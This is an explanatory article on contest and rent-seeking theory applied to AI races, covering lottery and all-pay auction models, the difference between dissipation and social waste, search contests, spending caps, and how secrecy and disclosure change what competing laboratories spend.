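# Wasted spending in winner-takes-all AI races

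## What a winner-takes-all spending contest is and what counts as waste

A winner-takes-all spending contest is a competition in which every competitor spends but only one wins the prize. Economists first studied such contests in fights over monopolies and trade protection, and later in patent races, lawsuits, wars and sport. Some AI races have the same structure. Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million for the first proof of a theorem. Two laboratories, A and B, could each spend $4 million on computing time for AI agents to work on it, and each must decide without knowing the other's choice. If AI can prove the theorem and only A tries, A gains $6 million. If both try, each has an even chance at the prize, for an average gain of $1 million after computing costs. If AI can't prove the theorem, each laboratory that tried loses $4 million.

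### The parts of a contest

The textbook *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as a situation in which several agents compete for a prize through costly actions. The prize may be a cheque, a patent, public office or a piece of land. In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays, but in a contest all spending is sunk, a feature that Konrad singles out in *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests*: players cannot get their money back whether they win or lose. For example, a laboratory that has run its agents for a month on a failed proof cannot recover what it spent running them.

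A player's expected payoff is p × V − x, where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of the prize and x is the amount the player spends. Only V is multiplied by p, because the player spends x whether they win or lose.

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. With the figures above, it is an equilibrium for both laboratories to try, because one that pulled out would give up an average gain of $1 million. But this outcome is poor for the two of them, since together they make $2 million, whereas a single attempt would have made $6 million.

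If the cost of an attempt rises to $6 million, each laboratory loses $1 million on average when both try. When neither tries, either could gain $4 million by trying instead. One laboratory trying while the other stays out would be an equilibrium, but two laboratories that cannot see each other have no obvious way to settle which one tries. The equilibrium that treats them alike is in mixed strategies, meaning that each picks its action at random with fixed probabilities. Here each tries with probability 80%, which makes the average payoff zero whether a laboratory tries or stays out, so neither gains by changing. Both try 64% of the time, and neither tries 4% of the time. This is a fair description even if the laboratories don't actually choose at random, as long as neither can predict the other's decision any better than these probabilities allow.

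Laboratories usually choose how much to spend as well as whether to spend, so the rule that turns spending into a chance of winning matters a great deal. In a lottery contest (or Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock), a player's chance equals its share of total spending. If A spends $3 million and B spends $1 million, A has a 75% chance of winning. Corchón's *The theory of contests* illustrates this rule with two political parties that buy advertising before an election. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins and everyone still pays, so a player who spends $3 million against a rival's $2.9 million takes the whole prize. Most real races probably lie between the two, because more computing power improves the odds but does not guarantee a win.

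### Two things a competitor does not know

Laboratory A is in the dark about what B spends, and also about feasibility, that is, whether the AI systems now available can prove the theorem at all. These are different sorts of ignorance. B's spending is a decision, which B takes with A in mind. Feasibility is a fact about the theorem and the machines, and it stays the same whatever either laboratory guesses about the other. (There may also be private information, a fact about one player that its rivals do not know. B may have a better unreleased model, for instance. That is separate from the question of whether B has decided to use it.)

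Competitors try to preserve the first kind of ignorance by keeping their work secret. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, recall that Andrew Wiles worked in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years and published one of his old papers every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing.

The two unknowns are hard to separate in practice because silence is evidence about both. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) points out that successes in competitive search are public, while failures often stay private. So if a year passes with no announcement from B, A cannot tell whether B never started, is about to finish, or has found that the approach is hopeless. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) describes how a company that sees neither its rival's breakthrough nor its rival's exit may carry on until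 it "wins" a project that was bound to fail.

The question "can AI win?" also has two readings. One is whether present systems can reach the goal at all, however much anyone spends. If they cannot, every AI attempt fails for the same reason (a common failure), the sponsor keeps the prize money and the theorem stays unproved. The other is whether AI can reach the goal before a competitor using other means, such as a mathematician working by hand. If the mathematician gets there first, A and B still lose their $4 million, but the proof exists and everyone can use it. More computing power might have let an AI system finish before the mathematician, but it would not help if the goal were out of reach. A laboratory that loses to the mathematician also learns rather little about whether its agents would have succeeded with another month.

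Beliefs about whether a goal is feasible can become outdated quickly, and a goal that is infeasible when a laboratory budgets for it may be feasible by the time the money is spent. In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported results on fluid flow that favoured "a more human path forward". By September, OpenAI had put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe such flow, according to *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), people mocked leading models a few years ago because they could not multiply numbers consistently, but on November 20, 2026, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

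### Rent dissipation is not the same as waste

Rent dissipation is all players' total spending as a share of the prize's value. When two laboratories each spend $4 million to compete for a $10 million prize, dissipation is 80%. Waste is the net value lost compared with the choice of a planner who counts everyone's gains and costs.

The two measures are the same in the cases that started the field. Tullock argued in 1967 that the struggle to secure a monopoly uses up most of the monopoly's profits. The lawyers and lobbyists in such a struggle create nothing, so all the spending is waste. The two measures differ when the spending creates something useful. Corchón notes that a planner would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might well subsidise research, even though both are contests.

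The example of the two laboratories shows how much dissipation and waste can differ. In every row below, each laboratory spends $4 million competing for a prize worth $10 million to the winner, so dissipation is always 80%. The figures are gains to society as a whole, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the laboratories' costs.

| What the spending does | One attempt | Two attempts | Waste if both try |
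| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decides who gets a $10 million licence that somebody would hold anyway | −4 | −8 | 8 |
| Produces a proof for certain; the proof is worth 10 to society | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Gives an even chance of a proof worth 30; both attempts succeed or both fail | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Gives an even chance of a proof worth 30; each attempt succeeds or fails independently | 11 | 14.5 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attempts fail together or independently. The second attempt adds nothing if they fail together, but if they fail independently, it raises the chance of a proof from one half to three quarters, which is worth more than the attempt costs.

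In that last case, the laboratories would not both try, because the winner receives only $10 million of the $30 million that the proof is worth. If both tried, each would have a three-in-eight chance of the prize, worth $3.75 million, against a cost of $4 million, so one stays out. Dissipation falls to 40%, but society is $3.5 million worse off than if both had tried. Waste can therefore come from too little spending as well as from too much.

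Economists who have applied this standard to the AI industry disagree on whether firms invest too much or too little. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, finds that competing firms invest well beyond the socially efficient level. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds too little investment, holding rivals' strategies fixed. Firms overspend partly because of business stealing, the part of a winner's gain that is only a loss to rivals. But developers also create benefits they don't collect, which leads them to underspend, and the second paper estimates that these benefits are larger than the business stealing.

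### Forms of waste

Duplicated attempts are the plainest form of waste. Much of the duplication is repeated failure, because a firm gains when its competitors work in the wrong direction and so has reason to keep its dead ends secret. According to Akcigit and Liu, drug companies pursuing the same medicine typically try, and then drop, similar compounds. They contrast this with the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work on a hard problem openly on his blog. Twenty-seven people wrote more than 800 comments and solved a generalisation of the problem in 37 days, partly because nobody had to repeat anyone else's mistakes.

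A failed attempt at something impossible is not necessarily a waste. A planner who thought there was an even chance that the theorem was within AI's reach would also have been right to pay for one attempt, even if it then failed. Money is wasted on a second attempt that is certain to fail if the first does, or when one firm keeps spending after another has found the dead end. Akcigit and Liu model the latter case with two firms that start on a risky line of research and can each switch to a safe one without the other seeing. They find that this secrecy also causes the opposite error, in which a firm that has discovered nothing and heard nothing from its rival may grow discouraged and abandon a good line of research. In their model, the firm that leaves too early is always the less productive one.

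Rushing wastes money by lowering the quality of the work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who compete to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and cannot see each other's progress. They used the field's public repository, which scores every structure for quality. Researchers finished the most promising structures more than two months sooner than the least promising, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups with less interest in being first, which suggests that the race lowered the quality, rather than the difficulty of the proteins. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run an entirely new experiment, which cost more than a careful first attempt would have.

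AI developers in a hurry may give up safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that trade speed against safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. In this model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), restraint is harder to sustain when detection is slow, because a firm has more to gain from breaking an agreed pace if it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Harm from reduced safety falls largely on people outside the contest, and the contestants' total spending would not include it.

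Unused capacity can also be waste. If a firm builds data centres for customers who then choose a rival, it still owns the data centres, and whether they are wasted depends on what else they can be used for. *The AI investment race* treats AI hardware as specialised, so that firms in a slump must sell it at fire-sale prices. A low price alone only moves money from seller to buyer. Society loses when the machines stand idle, or when the same money would have built something more useful.

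### Three kinds of AI contest

The largest sums go into contests for a dominant market position, and this spending is part of one of the biggest technology-driven investment booms in US history. Fortune (2026), reporting on the Bank for International Settlements' annual report, says every big data-centre company is making the same bet at once because each expects only a handful to dominate. *The AI investment race* calls the environment "winner-take-most", since several firms may end up with good positions. A dominant position may also not last as long as the spenders hope. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in AI models, though it still sees structural risks to competition.

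States compete for economic and military advantage, but whether the winner takes all is an open question. The American research institute RAND has modelled when one economy's temporary lead over another becomes a lasting constraint on the one behind. The Austrian institute oiip argues that the race is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China but quite different for other states, because they can get by with openly available models that reach the frontier's level within months.

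The third kind is the contest to be first with a result, such as a proof, a drug or a protein structure. The rule that only the first counts is often explicit, in a patent or a prize, but losers in science fare better than its reputation suggests. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences of being beaten to publication "are catastrophic when they're probably not".

In all three, competitors commit money before they know the outcome, they can see little of one another's efforts, and coming first is worth far more than coming second. None of them can be sure that AI will deliver what the prize requires. The three are similar enough that *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) offers one model, a "war of investment", for Cold War-style defence spending, competition between technology companies and research races. Two players sink capital to stay in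 the game, and the one that outlasts the other collects monopoly profits and keeps some benefit from the capital left over. The visibility of the spending varies. A data centre is hard to hide, although what runs inside it is not, while a laboratory can work on a theorem for months without anyone outside noticing. The incentives can also apply when the winner doesn't take all, because a scientist who wrongly believes that second place is worthless will rush as if it were.

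## Rent-seeking models: how much of a fixed prize the contestants spend

The oldest models of these contests assume a prize that exists whatever the contestants do, such as an import licence or a protected market. Economists call the income from such a prize a rent, meaning income beyond what its holder needs to stay in business. A rent by itself only moves money from one party to another. Rent seeking, as Tollison defines it in *The economic theory of rent seeking* (2012), turns such transfers into social costs, because people spend real effort and resources to capture them. How much they spend relative to the value of the prize depends largely on how likely the biggest spender is to win.

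### How a transfer uses up resources

In the 1950s, economists who measured the harm from monopolies got surprisingly small numbers. They counted the purchases people didn't make because of high prices, but not the extra money the remaining customers paid, since the monopolist gained what those customers lost. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls two studies that put the American loss at 0.07% and 0.01% of national product.

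In a 1967 article that three journals rejected, Tullock explained that a firm has to win a transfer before it can benefit from it. A firm will invest $99 to drive out its rivals if it can then earn a monopoly profit of $100. Its books will show a profit of $1, but the other $99 has been wasted. Tullock compared this to theft, in which the stolen money only changes hands but the burglar's time and the householder's locks are a real loss.

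Krueger named rent-seeking in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) and described how it works with import licences. Some governments gave out licences for materials in proportion to factory size, so owners had a reason to build capacity they didn't need, even if the total number of licences stayed the same. Krueger valued the rents in India in 1964 at 7.3% of national income, and those from import licences in Turkey in 1968 at about 15% of national product. These figures measure the prizes, not what people spent competing for them. She inferred the spending from the size of the prizes, reasoning that it would be surprising if nobody competed for them.

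*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) sets out the assumptions under which firms competing for a monopoly together spend its full value. Anyone may compete, and competing does not become more expensive as more firms do it. Firms then keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to their expected winnings, and on average they make no profit. Ten firms with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million will spend $100,000 each. The winner looks very profitable, while the nine losers, whom few people study, bear $900,000 of the cost. Posner thought this was why the costs had gone unnoticed for so long.

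The second assumption, that all the spending is wasted, is doubtful for AI. If rivals bid up the price of something scarce, part of what they pay is a gain to the seller, not a resource used up. This may be true of a good deal of what a laboratory spends on chips or a star researcher. The spending can also produce something useful. When regulators kept American air fares high, the airlines competed on service until their extra profit was gone. Passengers benefited somewhat from the better service, though by less than it cost.

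Tullock later doubted that contestants spend the whole prize. He objected in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (Tullock, 2001; first published in 1980) that the average and marginal costs of competing need not be equal. The lottery contest makes this objection precise.

### The lottery contest

Suppose a laboratory spends x while its rivals together spend Y. Its chance of winning a prize worth V is x/(x + Y), so its expected payoff is V × x/(x + Y) − x. One more dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The laboratory should stop when that increase, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly one dollar:

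V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1

If there are n equal laboratories and all spend the same, then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Putting these into the equation gives each laboratory's spending:

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Total spending is n times what each contestant spends, or V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of $100 million, two laboratories spend $25 million each, $50 million in all, and each has an expected profit of $25 million. Five spend $16 million each, $80 million in all, and each has an expected profit of $4 million. Ten spend $90 million in all. The total approaches the value of the prize as the number of contestants grows but never reaches it. Each laboratory keeps some expected profit because the first few million dollars it spends raise its chance of winning by more than the last few, and it stops when another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings.

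Tullock also let the odds of winning rise more or less than proportionately with spending, by raising each player's outlay to a power R before calculating its chance of winning. A player who spends twice as much as its rival has odds of two to one if R = 1 and four to one if R = 2. Two equal players competing for a prize V each spend R × V/4, so at R = 2 their combined spending equals the entire prize.

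For values above 2, the formula gives combined spending greater than the prize's value, V. This can't be an equilibrium, because either player would do better to spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other can win by spending very little, and then the first does better to spend again. In equilibrium, the players therefore use mixed strategies, choosing how much to spend at random, and their combined spending averages V.

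### The all-pay auction

In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins, however small its lead. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each value the prize at $100 million. If B were certain to spend $40 million, A would spend slightly more and win. B would then want to outbid A or drop out. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so each laboratory has to make its spending unpredictable.

In equilibrium, each contestant picks an amount at random, with every figure between zero and $100 million equally likely. If B does this, A wins with probability x/100 when it spends $x million. Its expected prize, in millions, is then 100 × x/100 = x, the same as its spending. A breaks even on average whatever it spends in that range, so it has no reason to stop choosing at random, and the same holds for B. Each spends $50 million on average, so together they spend an average of $100 million. Arye Hillman and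 John Riley analysed this contest in 1989. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1996 that equal players together spend the whole value of the prize on average, however many there are.

Total spending varies widely around the average, and in half of these contests the two laboratories together spend more than the prize is worth. A single race in which total spending exceeds the prize therefore does not prove that anyone miscalculated. In experiments, however, people often spend more than the theory predicts even on average.

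### Why a clear favourite lowers spending

Now suppose that A values the prize at $100 million and B at only $50 million. B will never spend more than $50 million, so A can always secure the prize for about that much and be $50 million better off. In equilibrium, A spends a random amount between zero and $50 million, for an average of $25 million. B stays out half the time and otherwise picks at random from the same range, for an average of $12.5 million. The total is $37.5 million. In general, if V1 is the higher value and V2 the lower, the expected total is:

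(V2/2) × (1 + V2/V1)

Two equal players spend the full $100 million if both value the prize at $100 million, and $50 million if both value it at $50 million. If A values it at $100 million and B at $50 million, they spend less than either equal pair. B spends less because it will probably lose, which lets A spend less too. This effect shrinks as their values get closer. If B's value rises to $90 million, the expected total is $85.5 million. Spending in a lottery contest is less sensitive to the gap in values because the weaker player always has some chance of winning. Total spending in a lottery is $33.3 million with values of $100 million and $50 million, compared with $50 million when both values are $100 million.

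In these models, a laboratory that pays half as much as its rival for each unit of computing power behaves like one that values the prize twice as highly. The models therefore predict the most spending when the leading laboratories are closely matched.

When spending falls, waste may fall by less. In the uneven all-pay auction, B values the prize less than its rival does but wins it a quarter of the time. This adds an average loss of $12.5 million to the $37.5 million the players spend, so the waste is $50 million.

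### A model of the race to AGI

Naudé and Dimitri (2018) applied contest theory to AI laboratories in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. They describe their model as an all-pay contest because the losers pay too, but its rule for winning is closer to a lottery. A team that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability a × x/(b + x + y), where a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology allows and b reflects how hard the research is. Unlike in an ordinary lottery contest, it is possible that nobody wins.

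Each team in this model maximises its chance of winning rather than its profit, as long as it does not lose money on average. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million, a is 40% and b is $10 million. A team with no active rival spends $30 million for a 30% chance of success, so its expected winnings equal its spending. A profit-maximising team would spend only $10 million, for a 20% chance and an expected profit of $10 million. The additional $20 million buys ten percentage points, which are worth only $10 million.

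In this model, only the team with the best combination of potential, cost and difficulty takes part. It spends so much that any weaker rival would lose money by entering, so a single contestant can spend the full expected value of the prize with no visible competition. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that there will always be few serious contenders for AGI, perhaps half a dozen.

The prediction that only one team will compete depends on teams caring about winning and not about profit. If the strongest team seeks profit, it spends less, and a weaker team may find it worthwhile to enter. The OECD also observes that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in AI models, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

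### Searching for the best result

Much AI work consists of repeated attempts, and only the best one counts. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) model such a contest in *Search Contests*. Each player pays a fixed cost per attempt, sees how good the result is, and either submits it or tries again. Players can't see their rivals' attempts, and the best submission wins the whole prize.

In equilibrium, every player submits the first result that clears a common threshold. A result exactly at the threshold would lose to every rival, so submitting it is worth nothing. A player at that point is indifferent between stopping and going on, which means that going on must be worth nothing either. On average, a result above the threshold wins with probability 1/n. If q is the chance that an attempt clears the threshold and c is its cost, then c must equal q × V/n, which gives:

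q = nc/V

If the prize is $100 million and each attempt costs $1 million, two players each hold out for a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 attempts on average. Five players each settle for the top 5%, which takes 20. Total spending averages $100 million in both cases. It also averages the full value of the prize in the all-pay auction, but here each player can follow a fixed rule instead of randomising its spending. Adding competitors makes every player less selective without changing total spending, and a planner who set the prize in this model would want only two players.

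If each player can make only a limited number of attempts, the players spend less than the full prize, because one may win when its rivals run out of attempts without a good result. If each of two players has a 20% chance of using up its attempts without clearing the threshold, and each can still submit its best earlier result, they spend 64% of the prize. Having more players can also be worthwhile, provided that rare results are far better than typical ones.

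Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider competitors that each direct a team of searchers under one common threshold. Two competitors with one searcher each spend the whole prize. With ten searchers each, they spend 53% of it, and as the teams grow the share falls towards the 50% that two players spend in a lottery contest. Each competitor bears the costs of its entire team, so it has the searchers settle sooner than they would if working for themselves. A laboratory that runs many AI agents on one problem is in a similar position, but the model fixes the size of each team, and a laboratory that could add agents freely might well spend more.

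### Long races and changing leaders

Many races have several rounds, and competitors can see who is ahead. Suppose two laboratories compete for $100 million in a best-of-three race, and each round is a lottery contest. They spend about $33 million between them in the first round. The winner of that round needs one more win and the loser needs two, so both spend less in the second round, about $19 million in total. The leader wins the second round three times out of four. If the laggard wins it, they spend $50 million on the third round. Total spending averages $64 million, compared with $50 million for a single round.

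Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that even a very long race often doesn't use up the whole prize. They study a tug-of-war, in which a player wins by getting a set number of rounds ahead. However large that number is, a fixed fraction of the prize remains unspent. Only the count of wins matters, not their order, so a lucky start keeps counting throughout the race. A player who falls far enough behind nearly gives up, and the leader can then win while spending little.

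The result changes if leads don't last. In one example, an incumbent and a challenger compete over many rounds, and in each round a change in technology or taste may reopen the contest. When that happens, the incumbent is strongly favoured but may lose its position. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round takes the prize. As the number of rounds and the incumbent's advantage both grow, total spending approaches the full value of the prize. The incumbent spends because it has so much to lose, and the challenger never gives up entirely because there will probably be another opening.

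Deng and colleagues show that spending comes close to the full prize only if each player is almost certain to be in a nearly hopeless position at some point before the end. They mention Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, whose strengths counted for much less once the technology changed. The same could happen to AI laboratories if a new training method made an old lead irrelevant. The comparison isn't exact, because players in the model earn nothing until the last round, while Nokia made money during the years it led.

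### Sharing the prize and capping the spending

One way to reduce spending is to guarantee each contestant part of the prize. If two laboratories each receive $20 million of a $100 million prize regardless of who wins, they compete only for the remaining $60 million. Total spending falls from $100 million to $60 million in an all-pay auction, and from $50 million to $30 million in a lottery contest.

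In a search contest with unlimited attempts, Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that spending depends only on the average prize and the prize for last place. Suppose five laboratories divide $100 million, with $60 million for the first, $25 million for the second, $15 million for the third and nothing for the others. They still spend $100 million in total, just as if the winner took everything, because they also compete for the lower prizes. If every laboratory gets $10 million and the winner gets an additional $50 million, they spend $50 million in total. The model assumes a fixed number of players, but in practice a $10 million prize for last place would attract many more entrants.

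Adding a second prize without reducing the first increases spending. Naudé and Dimitri recommend public rewards for AI that is useful but not dominant, because they want the remaining teams to invest more in quality. If a lesser system in the example above is worth $40 million and the team's chance of ending up with one is at most 50%, the team spends $50 million instead of $30 million. Naudé and Dimitri would combine these rewards with a tax on the winner that rises with the danger its system poses. A 50% tax on the original prize, with no second prize, would reduce the team's spending from $30 million to $10 million.

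A cap on spending can increase the total spent, as Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in 1998 in work on political lobbying. In the all-pay auction where A values the prize at $100 million and B values it at $50 million, suppose neither may spend more than $20 million. Both then spend exactly $20 million and have an even chance of winning. A expects to gain $30 million and B $5 million, and either would certainly lose if it spent less. Total spending rises from an expected $37.5 million to $40 million because the cap stops A from outspending B, which gives B a reason to spend more.

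The table shows the effect of different caps in this example, in millions of dollars. Waste is total spending plus the average loss when the prize goes to the player that values it less.

| Cap on each player | Total spending | Chance that A wins | Waste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5 | 75% | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 65 |
| 15 | 30 | 50% | 55 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 45 |

A cap of $15 million reduces spending but increases waste, because B wins more often. Only a cap below $12.5 million reduces waste. A cap between $25 million and $50 million does not change average spending.

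A cap can backfire and raise total spending only if the contestants are unevenly matched and tiny differences in spending decide the winner. When tiny differences decide the winner but both players value the prize at $100 million, a cap of $20 million each reduces total spending from $100 million to $40 million. In a lottery contest where the players value the prize at $100 million and $50 million, the same cap reduces total spending slightly, from $33.3 million to $31.6 million. A limit on computing power would therefore probably do the most good among evenly matched laboratories, provided someone could check that they complied.

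### When spending creates part of the prize

All these results treat the value of the prize as given, which is reasonable for an import licence but much less so for AI. Ozdenoren and Erkurt acknowledge this about their own model. They point out that when AI laboratories tune the design of their systems, a firm's earnings depend on how good its result is, and more than one firm can profit. Posner made a similar exception for patents in 1974. If a free market would produce too few inventions, the hope of a monopoly may attract the additional effort that society needs.

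Full dissipation does not necessarily mean total waste when the spending creates the prize. If two laboratories spend $100 million between them and one builds a system worth $100 million that would not otherwise exist, society breaks even.

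## Models in which no one sees what rivals spend

In most of the models so far, contestants choose their spending without seeing what their rivals spend, but they know who those rivals are and how much each one values the prize. A real laboratory may also hide its ability, how much it values the prize, or even whether it is competing. Revealing each of these has a different effect, and some of the effects are opposite.

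### Seeing a rival's spending

Suppose laboratory A values a prize at $100 million, B values it at $80 million, and the highest spender wins. If neither sees the other's spending, both have to randomise how much they spend. A spends $40 million on average and B spends $32 million, for a total of $72 million.

If A spends first and B can see how much, A spends $80 million, the most B would ever pay, and B stays out. If B spends first, A can outbid any amount B could sensibly spend, so B spends nothing and A wins for almost nothing. Making the spending visible can therefore raise the total from $72 million to $80 million or cut it nearly to zero, depending on who goes first.

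Spending has to be visible to deter anyone. If A spent $80 million in secret, B would not know that it should stay out.

The order of moves has a similar but milder effect in a lottery contest. The table shows both cases in millions of dollars. Waste again includes the average loss from the prize sometimes going to B, which values it at $20 million less.

| What the laboratories see | All-pay auction: spending | All-pay auction: waste | Lottery: spending | Lottery: waste |
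| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sees the other's spending | 72 | 80 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
| B sees A's spending, then chooses | 80 | 80 | 50 | 57.5 |
| A sees B's spending, then chooses | about 0 | about 0 | 40 | 48 |

In the all-pay auction, letting A go first raises spending but not waste. When spending is secret, B wins 40% of the time, which costs $8 million in value on average. When A goes first, it always wins, and avoiding that loss exactly offsets the $8 million rise in total spending.

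Laboratories may choose the cheapest order of spending without being told to. *The Generalized Stackelberg Equilibrium of the All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (Konrad and Leininger, 2005) lets each player decide whether to spend early, where the others can see it, or late. The strongest player prefers to wait. The others expect to gain nothing either way, so they don't mind going early, and in the most prominent equilibrium the strongest player wins at no cost. Earlier research on lottery contests found that players choose the same order and that both are better off. In the example above, if B goes first, A's expected profit rises from $30.9 million to $36 million and B's from $15.8 million to $16 million.

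The saving is smaller if another rival also waits. Suppose a third laboratory, C, values the prize at $50 million. If A and C both wait while B goes early, B still spends nothing, but A and C compete in secret and spend a combined $37.5 million on average, about half of what the three would spend if they all moved at the same time.

All these results hold only if whoever spends early spends nothing more later. If B could show that it had spent nothing and then start spending in secret, A could not safely reduce its own spending.

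In a lottery contest with three or more equal contestants, total spending is higher when contestants can see what rivals have spent. Three laboratories competing in secret for $100 million spend $22.2 million each, or $66.7 million in all. If they take turns and each sees what the earlier ones spent, they spend $35.9 million, $26.3 million and $16.7 million, or $78.9 million in all. The first spends heavily because the other two will see it and cut back, but they cut back by less than the first adds. If they cut back by more, the first could increase its profit by spending more and so lowering the total, which means it would not yet have reached its most profitable amount.

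All three laboratories do better under secrecy. Even the first laboratory's expected profit falls, from $11.1 million to $9.6 million, when its spending becomes visible. It can't avoid this by spending less, because the others would take advantage of its restraint.

Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, proves that every additional disclosure of earlier spending raises total spending in contests of this kind. Five players who move in turn spend more than 95% of the prize in total, which is more than 24 players spend when they move at once. Five players who move at once spend 80%. The order makes no difference only when there are two equal players. According to *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), the players' combined profit is highest when they all move at once and lowest when they move one at a time.

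Whether more spending is good depends on what it produces. Hinnosaar suggests that a regulator who wants less lobbying should keep lobbyists from seeing one another's efforts, while a sponsor who wants more research should use a public leaderboard or encourage teams to release early papers.

### Hidden ability

Now suppose each of two laboratories knows what the prize is worth to itself but not to its rival. Differences in ability work the same way, since having lower costs is like valuing the prize more. Each laboratory's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100 million, and the laboratory that spends the most wins.

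Suppose B's spending rises with its value according to some rule b. If A spends what the rule prescribes for a value of z, A wins whenever B's value is below z, which happens with probability z. If A's true value is v, its expected payoff is:

z × v − b(z)

A does best where a small increase in z adds as much to its expected prize as to its spending, so v = b′(z). In equilibrium A follows the same rule as B, which means that z = v and therefore b′(v) = v. A laboratory with a value of zero spends nothing, so the rule is:

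b(v) = v²/2

A laboratory that values the prize at $100 million spends $50 million, and one that values it at $50 million spends $12.5 million. Neither randomises, but a rival that doesn't know a laboratory's value can't predict its spending. Averaged over all values, each laboratory spends 1/6 of $100 million, so the expected total is 1/3 of $100 million, or $33.3 million.

If both laboratories learn both values before they spend, the contest is an ordinary all-pay auction. Averaging its expected total over all pairs of values gives 1/6 + 1/9 = 5/18, or $27.8 million. Spending falls because many pairs are unequal, and laboratories spend less in total when an all-pay auction has a clear favourite.

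Waste does not fall when the laboratories know each other's values. When values are private, the laboratory with the higher value always spends more and wins. When both know the values, they randomise their spending, and the one with the lower value sometimes wins. This costs 1/18, or $5.6 million, on average, which cancels the saving from lower spending.

The result is much more general than this example. Morath and Münster (2008), in *Private versus complete information in auctions*, show that players with independent private values earn the same on average whether or not they know each other's values, but that they spend less in an all-pay auction when they know them. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, conclude from this that if research spending also benefits outsiders, a ban on sharing such information would help those outsiders by keeping spending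 up, without reducing the firms' average earnings.

Firms that decide separately would not share their information anyway. Suppose firm A values the prize at $100 million. It expects a profit of $50 million if both firms keep their values secret, but only $36.8 million if it alone reveals its value. Rivals with low values then stay out, but a rival that values the prize at $90 million raises its spending from $40.5 million to $53.2 million because it knows it faces a strong opponent. Kovenock and colleagues prove that a firm does worse by committing to reveal its information, whatever its rival decides.

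The effect on spending reverses if the laboratories are uncertain about the same thing, such as how much customers will pay for a better model. Suppose the prize is worth the same to both, but each has seen only half the evidence. Each half contributes between zero and $50 million to the value, with every amount equally likely, so the prize is worth $50 million on average. If they keep their evidence private, they spend an average of $33.3 million in total and keep the rest as profit. If they pool it, both know what the prize is worth and compete on equal terms, so they spend all $50 million on average. Kovenock and colleagues find that firms would never agree to share this kind of information.

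AI laboratories are uncertain about both their rivals' positions and the value of winning. Computing costs and the quality of unreleased models vary from firm to firm, but the size of the future market is largely the same for all of them. Revealing costs would therefore tend to lower spending, while revealing market research would tend to raise it.

Contestants' ability and spending can each be hidden or visible, and Ludwig (2011), in *Contests*, compares all four combinations. Contestants prefer to know each other's values because they then spend less, while an organiser who wants them to work hard prefers the values to stay private. Letting one contestant see the other's effort also makes the one with the higher value more likely to win.

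### Not knowing who is competing

A laboratory may not even know whether it has a rival. In the opening example, an attempt at a $10 million prize cost $6 million, and two laboratories that could not see each other made no profit on average. If laboratory B could see that A had already started, B would stay out and A would gain $4 million.

That example has a fixed cost per attempt. The result is less clear when laboratories can choose how much to spend. A laboratory with a single possible rival spends less than it would if that rival were certain to compete, but one with many possible rivals may spend more than if all of them were certain to compete. Suppose each of several laboratories has a 20% chance of entering a lottery contest for $100 million. The table compares what each entrant spends, in millions of dollars, with what it would spend if every laboratory were certain to enter.

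| Possible contestants | Spending per entrant if all are certain to enter | Spending per entrant if each enters with 20% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 18.9 |

When everyone is certain to enter, each contestant spends less as the number of contestants grows, because an extra dollar improves its odds less. When entry is unlikely, each entrant spends more as the number of possible contestants grows. With two possible contestants, an entrant is probably alone and needs to spend hardly anything, but with ten it probably has at least one rival. *Contests with an unknown number of contestants* (Münster, 2006) finds that this increase occurs whenever the expected share of active contestants is low enough, and that it can occur even if contestants dislike risk.

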